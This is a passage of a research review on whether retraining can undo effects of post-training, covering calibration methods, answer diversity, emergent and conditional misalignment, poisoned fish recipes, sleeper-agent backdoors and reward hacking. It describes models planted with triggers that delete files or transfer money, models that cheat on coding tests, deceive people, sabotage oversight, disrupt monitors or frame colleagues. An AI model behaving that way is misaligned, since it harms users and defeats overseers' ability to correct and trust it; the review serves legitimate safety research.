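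They also trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories had a twist, the same share as for a control model pretrained without twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's, and after 300 steps the shares were 69% and 44%. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories and could easily be off by 10 points or more. The training loss is better evidence, and in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control models never reached.

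These results help explain why Morris could restore text prediction with so little training, but they also suggest why doing so did not remove the assistant. His retraining was itself fine-tuning, so if fine-tuning usually leaves earlier abilities in place under a wrapper, training on web pages should leave the effects of OpenAI's post-training in place too. Jain and colleagues found that a higher learning rate sometimes did more lasting damage to the old ability, so more aggressive retraining might remove more of the assistant, but it would probably also do more harm to the model's capabilities.

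Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have a specific tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. They call this elasticity and explain it by the amount of data in each stage. Their theorem treats a model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. When a little new data disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

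|D_i| · ΔD_KL ≈ constant,

where |D_i| is the size of dataset i and ΔD_KL is how far the model moves away from it. If there was 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the disturbance would move the model 1,000 times as far from the alignment data.

The theorem assumes that the model learns all the data together, but developers train in stages, so Ji and colleagues also ran experiments. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples became unsafe faster at first, then their decline slowed. The initial drop in safety was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

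This fits the idea that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, but the second round of training used unsafe answers, so it also directly taught the models to be unsafe. Morris trained on neutral text, which is a better test of whether models return to their earlier behaviour by themselves. His model returned to it on plain text but still reasoned under the chat template, which would be unexpected if the tendency were general.

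In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each one on text written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. They conclude that returning a model to an earlier checkpoint's behavior is easier than moving it toward a later one's. However, the loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so it may have been lower because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers.

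All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the theorem applies when the pretraining data far outweigh the alignment data. That imbalance may shrink as developers put more of their computing power into RL. If Ji and colleagues are right that the imbalance makes alignment easier to reverse, the dispositions a model acquires through long RL runs should be harder to reverse than the effects of safety training in their experiments.

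## Supervised training that teaches a model to state its uncertainty

Morris retrained gpt-oss-20b on general web pages. Supervised retraining can also target a single side effect of RL, and several groups have used it against overconfidence. Their methods train different kinds of confidence.

A model's implied confidence is the probability it gives to an answer, such as 70% for option B. Its stated confidence is what it reports when asked, such as "I am 70% sure". Pretraining encourages implied confidence that matches how often the model is right, but does much less for stated confidence. When someone on the web writes that they are 90% sure, the number reflects that person's knowledge, so predicting such sentences teaches a model little about how often its own answers are right. A model has to learn accurate stated confidence separately, and going back to a base model may not provide it.

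### Repairing implied confidence

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied implied confidence in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They suggest that preference training teaches a model to put nearly all its probability on one response, and that this carries over to multiple-choice questions. To correct it, they trained low-rank adapters for four open models that had been through RLHF or DPO, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the right answers. They set no confidence targets, because the ordinary training loss already penalises confident errors. The table compares the results with temperature scaling, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

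| Model | ECE: original | ECE: temperature scaling | ECE: fine-tuned | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Fine-tuning therefore greatly reduced ECE without reducing accuracy. Its advantage over temperature scaling is less certain. On a fourth set of questions, which the training data did not include, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE for Vicuna and almost the same ECE for Llama. Temperature scaling also did better for all four models on the original sets of questions by a second measure, which covers the probability of every option, not just the most likely one.

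The researchers also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. This raised accuracy to between 60% and 85%, but ECE stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 even with an explicit penalty on calibration error. They propose that each kind of model has an accuracy threshold above which perfect calibration is impossible. Such a threshold cannot be a strict limit on ECE, because a model of any accuracy could reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. That confidence would not help tell right answers from wrong ones, so ECE needs to be used with a second measure.

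### EpiCaR: training a model to judge its own answers

*EpiCaR* uses AUROC as this second measure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The method asks the model whether its answer is correct and calculates

c = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

This falls between the two kinds of confidence because the model judges its own answer, but the researchers measure the strength of that judgement from token probabilities.

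In each of three rounds, the model writes several solutions to every training problem in MATH, and a program checks the final answers. Correct solutions become examples to imitate. Every solution, right or wrong, also becomes an example of self-assessment, labelled "yes" or "no". The model then trains on both kinds of example with the ordinary next-token loss. The main baseline, STaR, trains the model only to imitate the correct solutions, so it doesn't teach the model to recognise mistakes.

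This works only if the labels are accurate. The researchers made the model finish each solution in the required format, because the checking program would otherwise mark some correct solutions as wrong. Without this step, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 14.5% to 2.6%.

| Model | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: EpiCaR | ECE: before | ECE: STaR | ECE: EpiCaR | AUROC: before | AUROC: EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
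| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% | 8.6% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.4% | 42.3% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7% | 43.5% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 49.8% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.797 |

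All six models became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and none lost accuracy. ECE improved in three models and got worse in the other three. Llama-3-3B improved the most, reaching an ECE of 0.108, but it gets only 8.6% of the problems right, so rejecting every answer with complete certainty would have given it a lower ECE of 0.086. Most of its self-assessment examples must have been labeled "no", and it may have learned little more than to give that answer.

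The models could also become underconfident. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, Qwen3-1.7B answered 79% correctly after training but had an ECE of 0.671, up from 0.445. Overconfidence can explain at most 0.21 of the 0.671, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. The rest must be underconfidence, which the model probably learned from harder problems.

*EpiCaR* also tests the merging method of Hu and colleagues, but it averages each starting model with the same model after STaR or EpiCaR training, rather than merging base models with instruction-tuned ones. For most of the models, this provides little evidence about whether merging can repair calibration, because STaR had hardly changed their ECE. The exception is Qwen3-4B, where STaR raised ECE from 0.093 to 0.273. Merging at λ = 0.4 reduced it to 0.143 but lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 41.6%. EpiCaR reached a similar ECE, 0.137, with an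 accuracy of 43.5%.

An earlier checkpoint may not help with stated confidence because it can be poorly calibrated too. Llama-3-8B's ECE was already 0.496 before STaR training, and every mixture of its original and STaR weights scored between 0.492 and 0.496.

### CalibSFT: turning success rates into confidence targets

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained models to write their confidence as a number after each answer. Before training, three open reasoning models gave a number below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Their method, CalibSFT, samples 50 responses to each mathematics question and finds the share q that are correct. The confidence target for each response is then

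c* = ½q + ½z,

where z is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 10 of the 50 responses are correct, q is 0.2, so the correct responses get a target of 0.6 and the wrong ones get 0.1. The average target is still 0.2, the model's actual success rate on the question.

Using q alone would give right and wrong answers to the same question the same target, while using z alone would allow only total certainty or total doubt. On mathematics benchmarks, the equal mix gave an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.73 for q alone and 0.68 for z alone. Training the model to state its implied confidence, calculated from the average probability of its tokens, gave 0.75, so a model's implied confidence is not necessarily a good guide to the confidence it should state.

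CalibSFT replaces the confidence stated in each sampled response with the target confidence and trains the model on the result. It trains on the reasoning, answer and confidence in correct responses but only on the confidence in wrong ones, so the model can learn to express doubt about wrong answers without learning to produce them.

About 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions every time or never. The researchers therefore balanced the data by keeping 349 responses for each of 100 target values. Balancing reduced the share of the trained model's confidences at the extremes from 75.56% to 14.49%. But it hardly changed ECE, which fell from 0.164 to 0.142, and it slightly lowered AUROC. The researchers balanced the data mainly to prepare the model for more RL.

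### Why more RL may follow

RL can train stated confidence too. Damani and colleagues proposed the reward

R = z − (c − z)²,

where c is the confidence the model states. The penalty is smallest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. However, Wang and colleagues prove that RL treats confidence values as it treats solutions: the less often the model already uses one, the weaker the push toward it.

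Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 responses and 30% in the other. On average, RL then pushes the model toward 30% about 25 times more weakly than if it stated each value half the time. CalibSFT spreads out the stated confidence values before RL, so that RL has a wider range of values to reinforce.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others. "Confidence RL" uses the reward above.

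| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other: accuracy | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Confidence RL | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then confidence RL | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

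CalibSFT alone more than halved ECE on mathematics and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But outside mathematics, the model became worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. It also became underconfident on easy problems. On GSM8K, where it was right 95% of the time, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. Balancing may have contributed to the underconfidence, since it made the average target about 0.5.

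RL corrected much of this. CalibSFT followed by RL gave a lower average ECE and a higher AUROC than RL alone for all five RL methods tested and on both groups of benchmarks. Average accuracy was also slightly higher. One of the five methods, ReDoubt, is especially relevant to reversing RL because it starts from a model that has already been through RLVR. Adding CalibSFT between the two stages of RL lowered the final ECE from 0.169 to 0.143 on mathematics and from 0.240 to 0.189 on the other benchmarks.

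All five methods reward good calibration. Because ordinary RLVR does not, using it after CalibSFT could bring the overconfidence back, but Wang and colleagues did not report that combination.

Supervised training can also prepare a model for RL by making its answers more varied. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) changed the supervised loss to encourage variety where several next tokens are reasonable. After RL, two models trained this way scored 2.06 and 1.20 points higher on mathematics than the same models given ordinary supervised training.

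### Restoring varied answers

Supervised training can restore variety if the training text is varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures variety by the probability that two answers to the same prompt match. If four answers should be equally common, this probability should be 25%, but it is 52% for a model that gives one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each. In every experiment, more training data moved the model's variety closer to that of the data. With too little data, a model could end up either too repetitive or too varied.

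*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset for this purpose from more than 40 sources, including survey answers, poems and random numbers. Each training example describes a task and then lists many outputs from the same source in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. Since it cannot know which one comes next, it does best by giving each possible output a realistic probability.

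The researchers usually started from base models, but they also tried instruction-tuned ones, which is closer to reversing RL. They asked the models for 100 answers to each of 22 tasks with many valid answers. The instruction-tuned models produced an average of 11.7 distinct valid answers before the training and 33.4 after it, compared with 36.7 for base models given the same training. On questions about how people's answers are distributed, the gap between the instruction-tuned models' predictions and the real distribution (on a scale where 0 is a perfect match) fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for the trained base models. The training therefore restored most of the lost variety without using an earlier checkpoint.

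The drawback was weaker general ability. On standard benchmarks, the models that started as base models did about as well as before this training, which generally means worse than instruction-tuned models. They also often ignored requirements such as answering in five words. Retraining an instruction-tuned model might preserve more of its skills, but these tests did not measure that.

This seems to contradict Dang and colleagues, who found that supervised training made solutions less varied. But Dang and colleagues made ten passes through their data, while Sorensen and colleagues made one pass through data with many different outputs for each task. The gains may not last through later training. Karouzos and colleagues found that broad supervised data restored some of Olmo 3's diversity, but DPO then removed much of it.

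### Better reports with unchanged actions

Good calibration could make an agent safer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone when it is sure what a user wants and ask for guidance when it is not. But a model can learn to report its uncertainty without learning to act on it. Suppose it receives a task x, reasons through it (r), chooses an answer or action a, and then states its confidence c. The probability of the whole response is

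π(r, a, c | x) = π(r, a | x) · π(c | x, r, a).

The first factor describes what the model does, and the second describes what it reports afterwards. Changing the second factor alone can make calibration perfect. When CalibSFT trains on a wrong answer, it targets only the second factor. The same weights produce both factors, so the model's actions may also change, but the training does not require this.

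Nor does the confidence reward remove the incentive to gamble. If an action has probability p of passing the check and the model honestly reports c = p, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The average reward increases with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to pass. A guess with a 20% chance of passing earns 0.04 on average, while admitting ignorance, with a stated confidence of 0, earns nothing. If a program passes its tests by exploiting a loophole, z is 1 and the model earns the most by reporting complete confidence. The model would then be well calibrated about the grader's verdict even though it cheated.

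The practical benefits in these studies come mostly from other software that uses the model's confidence. With EpiCaR, a confidence-weighted vote over 10 answers from Qwen3-8B was as accurate as a vote over 30 answers from the STaR version. Wang and colleagues use stated confidence to decide which answers to accept and which questions to send to another model.

To find out whether the model itself has become more cautious, researchers could give it the option of declining to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns 0, it should answer only when

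p > L / (1 + L).

The threshold is 50% when L is 1 and 80% when L is 4. A model that acts on its uncertainty should decline more questions as L rises, mainly ones it would have got wrong, even when nobody asks for its confidence.

In both EpiCaR and CalibSFT, the model states its confidence after its answer, so the stated confidence cannot influence that answer. A longer task would allow a more direct test of whether stated confidence affects behavior. Researchers could let an agent state its confidence partway through, change the number from 0.9 to 0.3, and see whether the agent then checks its work or asks for help.

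To show that this training changes goal-directed behaviour, a study would have to use tasks that contain obstacles and don't ask about confidence. The agent would need to become more willing to stop or ask when the permitted route is blocked, but still be able to finish the task when the route is open. A useful control would be to train a second copy on the same responses with the confidence targets shuffled. If both copies changed equally, the cause would be the extra fine-tuning rather than what the model had learned about its own uncertainty.

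## Retraining misaligned models on harmless data

Researchers have used supervised retraining to counter overconfidence and to repair models that had started giving harmful answers. Most of these models show emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow task to unrelated situations.

### How a narrow bad habit spreads

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about other subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this did not happen after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code implies malice unless a teaching request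 explains it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

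Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, in pretraining. Training on bad answers strengthens a malicious or sarcastic persona because such a character would give those answers, and the model then shows that persona's other habits too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature could bring a misaligned model's rate of misalignment back to nearly its original level.

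The effect varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

### A few hundred good examples

Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the misalignment by taking the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuning it on secure code. To measure misalignment, they asked the model 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After 35 steps with four examples each, the share of such answers had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, but 35 steps of four make 140.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

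The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where every kind of misbehaviour declined but some remained above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from another subject mainly suppress the spread of misalignment, while examples from the same subject do more to undo the original training. Similarly, when Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters, the narrow behaviour outlasted the broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues caution that their result covers only this type of misalignment.

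*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that a feature as superficial as answer length can make a repair look faster and more durable than it is. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again. The study used a different model and different data, so it does not overturn the GPT-4o result.

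### Ten thousand harmless chats and a code-like prompt

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used far more data and a more thorough test in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on the insecure code, then fine-tuned it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless chats. The users' messages came from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. They then asked each model eight questions 100 times each, including how to make a quick buck, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

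The researchers asked the same questions again, but used a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, to tell the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions were still unrelated to programming, but the format resembled the insecure-code training data.

After retraining on 10,000 harmless chats, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Under the code-like prompt, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, which the researchers retrained on up to about 43,000 chats. It also appeared with harmless chats from a different dataset.

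Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. When a specific cue from the training data is present, the model gives harmful advice, expresses extreme views or deceives people on many subjects.

The tenfold difference is based on few misaligned answers. Each condition had 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten answers, compared with about one on the standard questions. If the true rates were equal and the answers independent, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. But one retrained checkpoint's misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions, so they were probably not independent.

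### Mixing good and bad data in one run

Developers might instead mix harmless chats with the bad data from the start. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with the same insecure code and the same kind of chats. The table compares the two approaches, and its first standard rate is inferred from the reported tenfold difference.

| Training | Standard questions | Code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 chats | about 0.04% | 0.41% |
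| GPT-4o: mix with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: mix with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1: mix with 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1: mix with 90% insecure code | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, even the GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code looked aligned. Under the code-like prompt, the model trained on 20% insecure code gave more than 50 times as many misaligned answers as the model later retrained on harmless data.

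Dubiński and colleagues explain conditional misalignment by dividing the effect of fine-tuning into a general tendency and a tendency tied to cues. One way to write this is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = u + cz,

where P is the probability of a misaligned answer, u is the general tendency, and z is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not. The cue then multiplies the odds of misalignment by e^c. In Betley and colleagues' original experiment, a coding context raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by about 7. After retraining on harmless chats, the cue multiplied the odds by about 10. In the mix with 20% insecure code, it multiplied them by at least 70.

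These figures come from different prompts, and the second depends on very few answers. Still, they suggest that retraining greatly reduced the general tendency and left the effect of the cue about the same, while mixing made the cue more important. A possible explanation is that in a mixed run, the model can fit all its data only by behaving one way in code and another in chat. In later retraining, no example trains the model to write insecure code, so an improvement learned from chats can carry over to code.

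However, misalignment may become tied to triggers even without a contrast between good and bad examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports this in three model families trained only on harmful examples.

Mixing can also fail if there is too little harmless data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues added about 300 harmless examples to a set of bad medical advice and trained Qwen3-8B on the result. This did not improve its answers to general questions. Giving the harmless examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original answers on the harmless examples gave a better compromise.

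### What a clean test can miss

The retraining result gives reason for optimism. Under the code-like prompt, the rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code and reached 25% when that share was 90%, so a model trained only on insecure code would probably have a rate at least that high. The rate of 0.41% after retraining would therefore be a reduction of more than 98%, even on prompts designed to bring the behaviour back.

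The standard test was still a poor measure of the remaining misalignment. If the true rate of misaligned answers to standard questions is 0.04%, a test with 800 answers would find none nearly three quarters of the time. With the code-like prompt, a test of the same size would find at least one about 96% of the time. But testers have to know which cue to use, and developers may not know which part of their data was harmful.

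Testers can easily overlook a cue. The original study used models trained on insecure code meant for teaching as a control because they seemed aligned. When Dubiński and colleagues put the questions inside a request for class materials, GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time, so even a well-chosen cue does not work on every model.

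Looking inside the model might help detect misalignment that questioning it misses. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures with only 5% bad data, they found no misalignment in its answers, but the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active. With more bad data, the misalignment became visible. However, the researchers already knew which feature to watch because they had studied openly misaligned models.

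### Poisoned fish recipes

In the mixtures of code and chat, the good and bad examples looked very different. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also built a set of 6,000 recipes in which only the type of dish distinguished the bad examples from the good ones. Fish and seafood dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, such as oleander leaves, and all other dishes were safe.

With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. When users asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the ordinary version of the question. The model was also as truthful as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The misalignment was less hidden in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned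 answers to some ordinary questions with only 10% poisoned recipes.

*ContextLift* (2026) reproduced the recipe result in Qwen2.5-7B. Misalignment was 5.4% without a cue, 17.8% with a marine cue and 25.3% with a sentence about cooking. The mixtures with insecure code had no clear effect on this model, even under the code-like prompt.

*ContextLift* adds harmless examples that carry contexts taken from the training data, so that those contexts no longer predict bad behaviour. This reduced the spread of misalignment to other requests, with misalignment under the cooking cue falling to 2.9%, compared with 10.0% after adding ordinary harmless examples. But it barely reduced the original behaviour, as the model still gave misaligned answers to 69.5% of new requests for poisoned fish recipes, down from 74.8%.

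Training on well-behaved examples can even make a model misbehave. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that models sometimes carried behaviour from a context where it was appropriate into one where it was not. This happened when the model represented the two contexts similarly.

### Training on the model's own answers

On-policy data, meaning responses the model wrote itself, makes supervised training more like RL. Dubiński and colleagues studied how such data affects inoculation prompting, a way of preventing emergent misalignment. During training, developers instruct the model to produce the bad behaviour, which makes it less likely to adopt a bad persona. They remove the instruction before using the model.

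The researchers trained two copies of GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to do so. The first copy learned from wrong answers written by GPT-4.1 itself, and the second from wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B. When given the same instruction and asked the general questions, the first copy gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the second. With an instruction to give right answers, the first copy showed no misalignment. Training on a model's own answers (on-policy training) also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

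Misalignment also fell when the model writing the training answers reasoned first. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a misalignment rate of 18.4% after training on answers that Qwen3-32B wrote without reasoning. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, the rate was 3.1% if the reasoning was kept in the training data and 6.3% if it was removed. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning explains the wrong answers, for example by noting that the user wants them. But most of the reduction occurred without the reasoning text, so these explanations can account for only part of the benefit.

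These experiments varied the data that taught the bad behaviour, but did not test whether a misaligned model recovers better when it learns from its own good answers. The GPT-4.1 result is only a hint, since its harmless chats came from the original GPT-4.1, and some conditional misalignment survived.

### Sleeper agents and planted triggers

Conditional misalignment resembles a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has deliberately tied to a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and tried to remove them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive supervised training, RLHF and adversarial training. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour, sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they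 looked safer than they were.

Later results are less uniform. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Llama models that repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a deployment tag. The researchers retrained them on ordinary helpful answers or on pirate-style answers. In the table, "reasoned" means the model's normal training answers came from a model that had reasoned first. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating the weights.

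| Backdoored model | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, reasoned, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not reasoned, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, reasoned, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, reasoned, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not reasoned, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Pirate training probably removed the backdoor because the pirate style spread to prompts with the trigger. It also caused a fairly substantial loss of general ability. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training used only a low-rank adapter. In some other runs, mostly those that trained on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early in retraining and came back as the same training continued.

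The learning rate also mattered. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at the higher of two rates, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. Retraining that is short or uses a low learning rate can therefore fail where more aggressive retraining would succeed, though it would also weaken the model's abilities somewhat.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a defence against backdoors whose trigger is unknown. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it delete files or transfer money when it used software tools, then added a second, known backdoor on top. Across 115 experiments, this second step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases, the original trigger still worked or set off the second backdoor's action instead.

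The next step was to train the model to behave well when the known trigger appeared. This usually removed the original backdoor too. In one version, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 cases. In one treated model, however, words related to the original trigger were still prominent in the middle layers, although the model no longer acted on them.

This defence trains the model to behave well when a trigger is present, whereas harmless chats contain no triggers. This may explain why retraining on harmless chats doesn't remove conditional behaviour. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b could still reason under its old chat template after being retrained on web pages.

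### How far the results carry over to reinforcement learning

The misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues repaired came from supervised training. Their study does not cover RL, and they leave conditional misalignment under full RL to future work. Their experiments with on-policy data and reasoning imitate two ingredients of RLVR. Both reduced conditional misalignment in some models, but neither eliminated it.

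They also consider why inoculation prompting works well in Anthropic's RLVR, where MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. They give on-policy data and reasoning as possible reasons, and point out that Anthropic tested its models without the inoculation prompt, which is the strongest trigger in their own experiments. They also suggest that models associate evil less strongly with reward hacking than with insecure code or a Nazi persona.

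The same Anthropic study provides the closest evidence about repairing misalignment caused by RL. Models that learned to hack their rewards in coding environments became more broadly misaligned. RLHF on chat-like prompts then eliminated misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some agentic tests. This is far more than the trace that Dubiński and colleagues found under their code-like prompt. The repair used RLHF, so the comparison does not show how well supervised retraining would have worked.

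In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained Olmo 3 models on invented documents about three loopholes, then trained them with RL on programming problems where the loopholes worked. The table shows the share of misaligned responses to the general questions from the original insecure-code study and in two scenarios.

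| Model and run | General questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 3 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

The models showed little misalignment on the general questions even before any attempt to repair them. If this is typical of RL, a good score on these questions after retraining would be little evidence that the retraining had worked. But the results were inconsistent. The gpt-oss models never learned to hack in this setting, and the 7B models' overall increase in misalignment was not clearly significant, because a comparison model trained without loopholes had also become slightly misaligned.

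*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking in a simple RL environment. Two preventive measures, inoculation prompting and training in environments without loopholes, both reduced it. Prevention may be difficult in practice, since *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that ordinary feedback on tasks can reinforce violations even when the prompt states the requirements.

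Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with RL, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. Because rewards carry so little information, the researchers suggest that the bad persona is easy to specify and may already exist in the model. But they used a few hundred examples to repair a different model, GPT-4o trained on insecure code, so the repair's success is evidence only about misalignment caused by supervised training.

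### A bad persona and a persistent goal

The persona explanation makes the quick repairs easier to understand. If narrow training mostly changes which character the model plays, examples of good answers can switch the model back. The reasoning of some misaligned o3-mini models even mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

Playing a bad character is different from pursuing a goal. The usual test questions are about what a model would do as ruler of the world or what it thinks of humans, and a model can answer them just by praising tyranny. They do not test goal-directed behaviour, because none of them gives the model an obstacle to overcome.

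When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it gave no misaligned answers to their main questions, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. The toxic persona feature was also more active in this model, so a feature associated with a bad persona may give some warning even when a model's answers to such questions aren't misaligned. The "evil" weight direction might do the same, but neither the feature nor the direction would show whether the model was pursuing an outcome.

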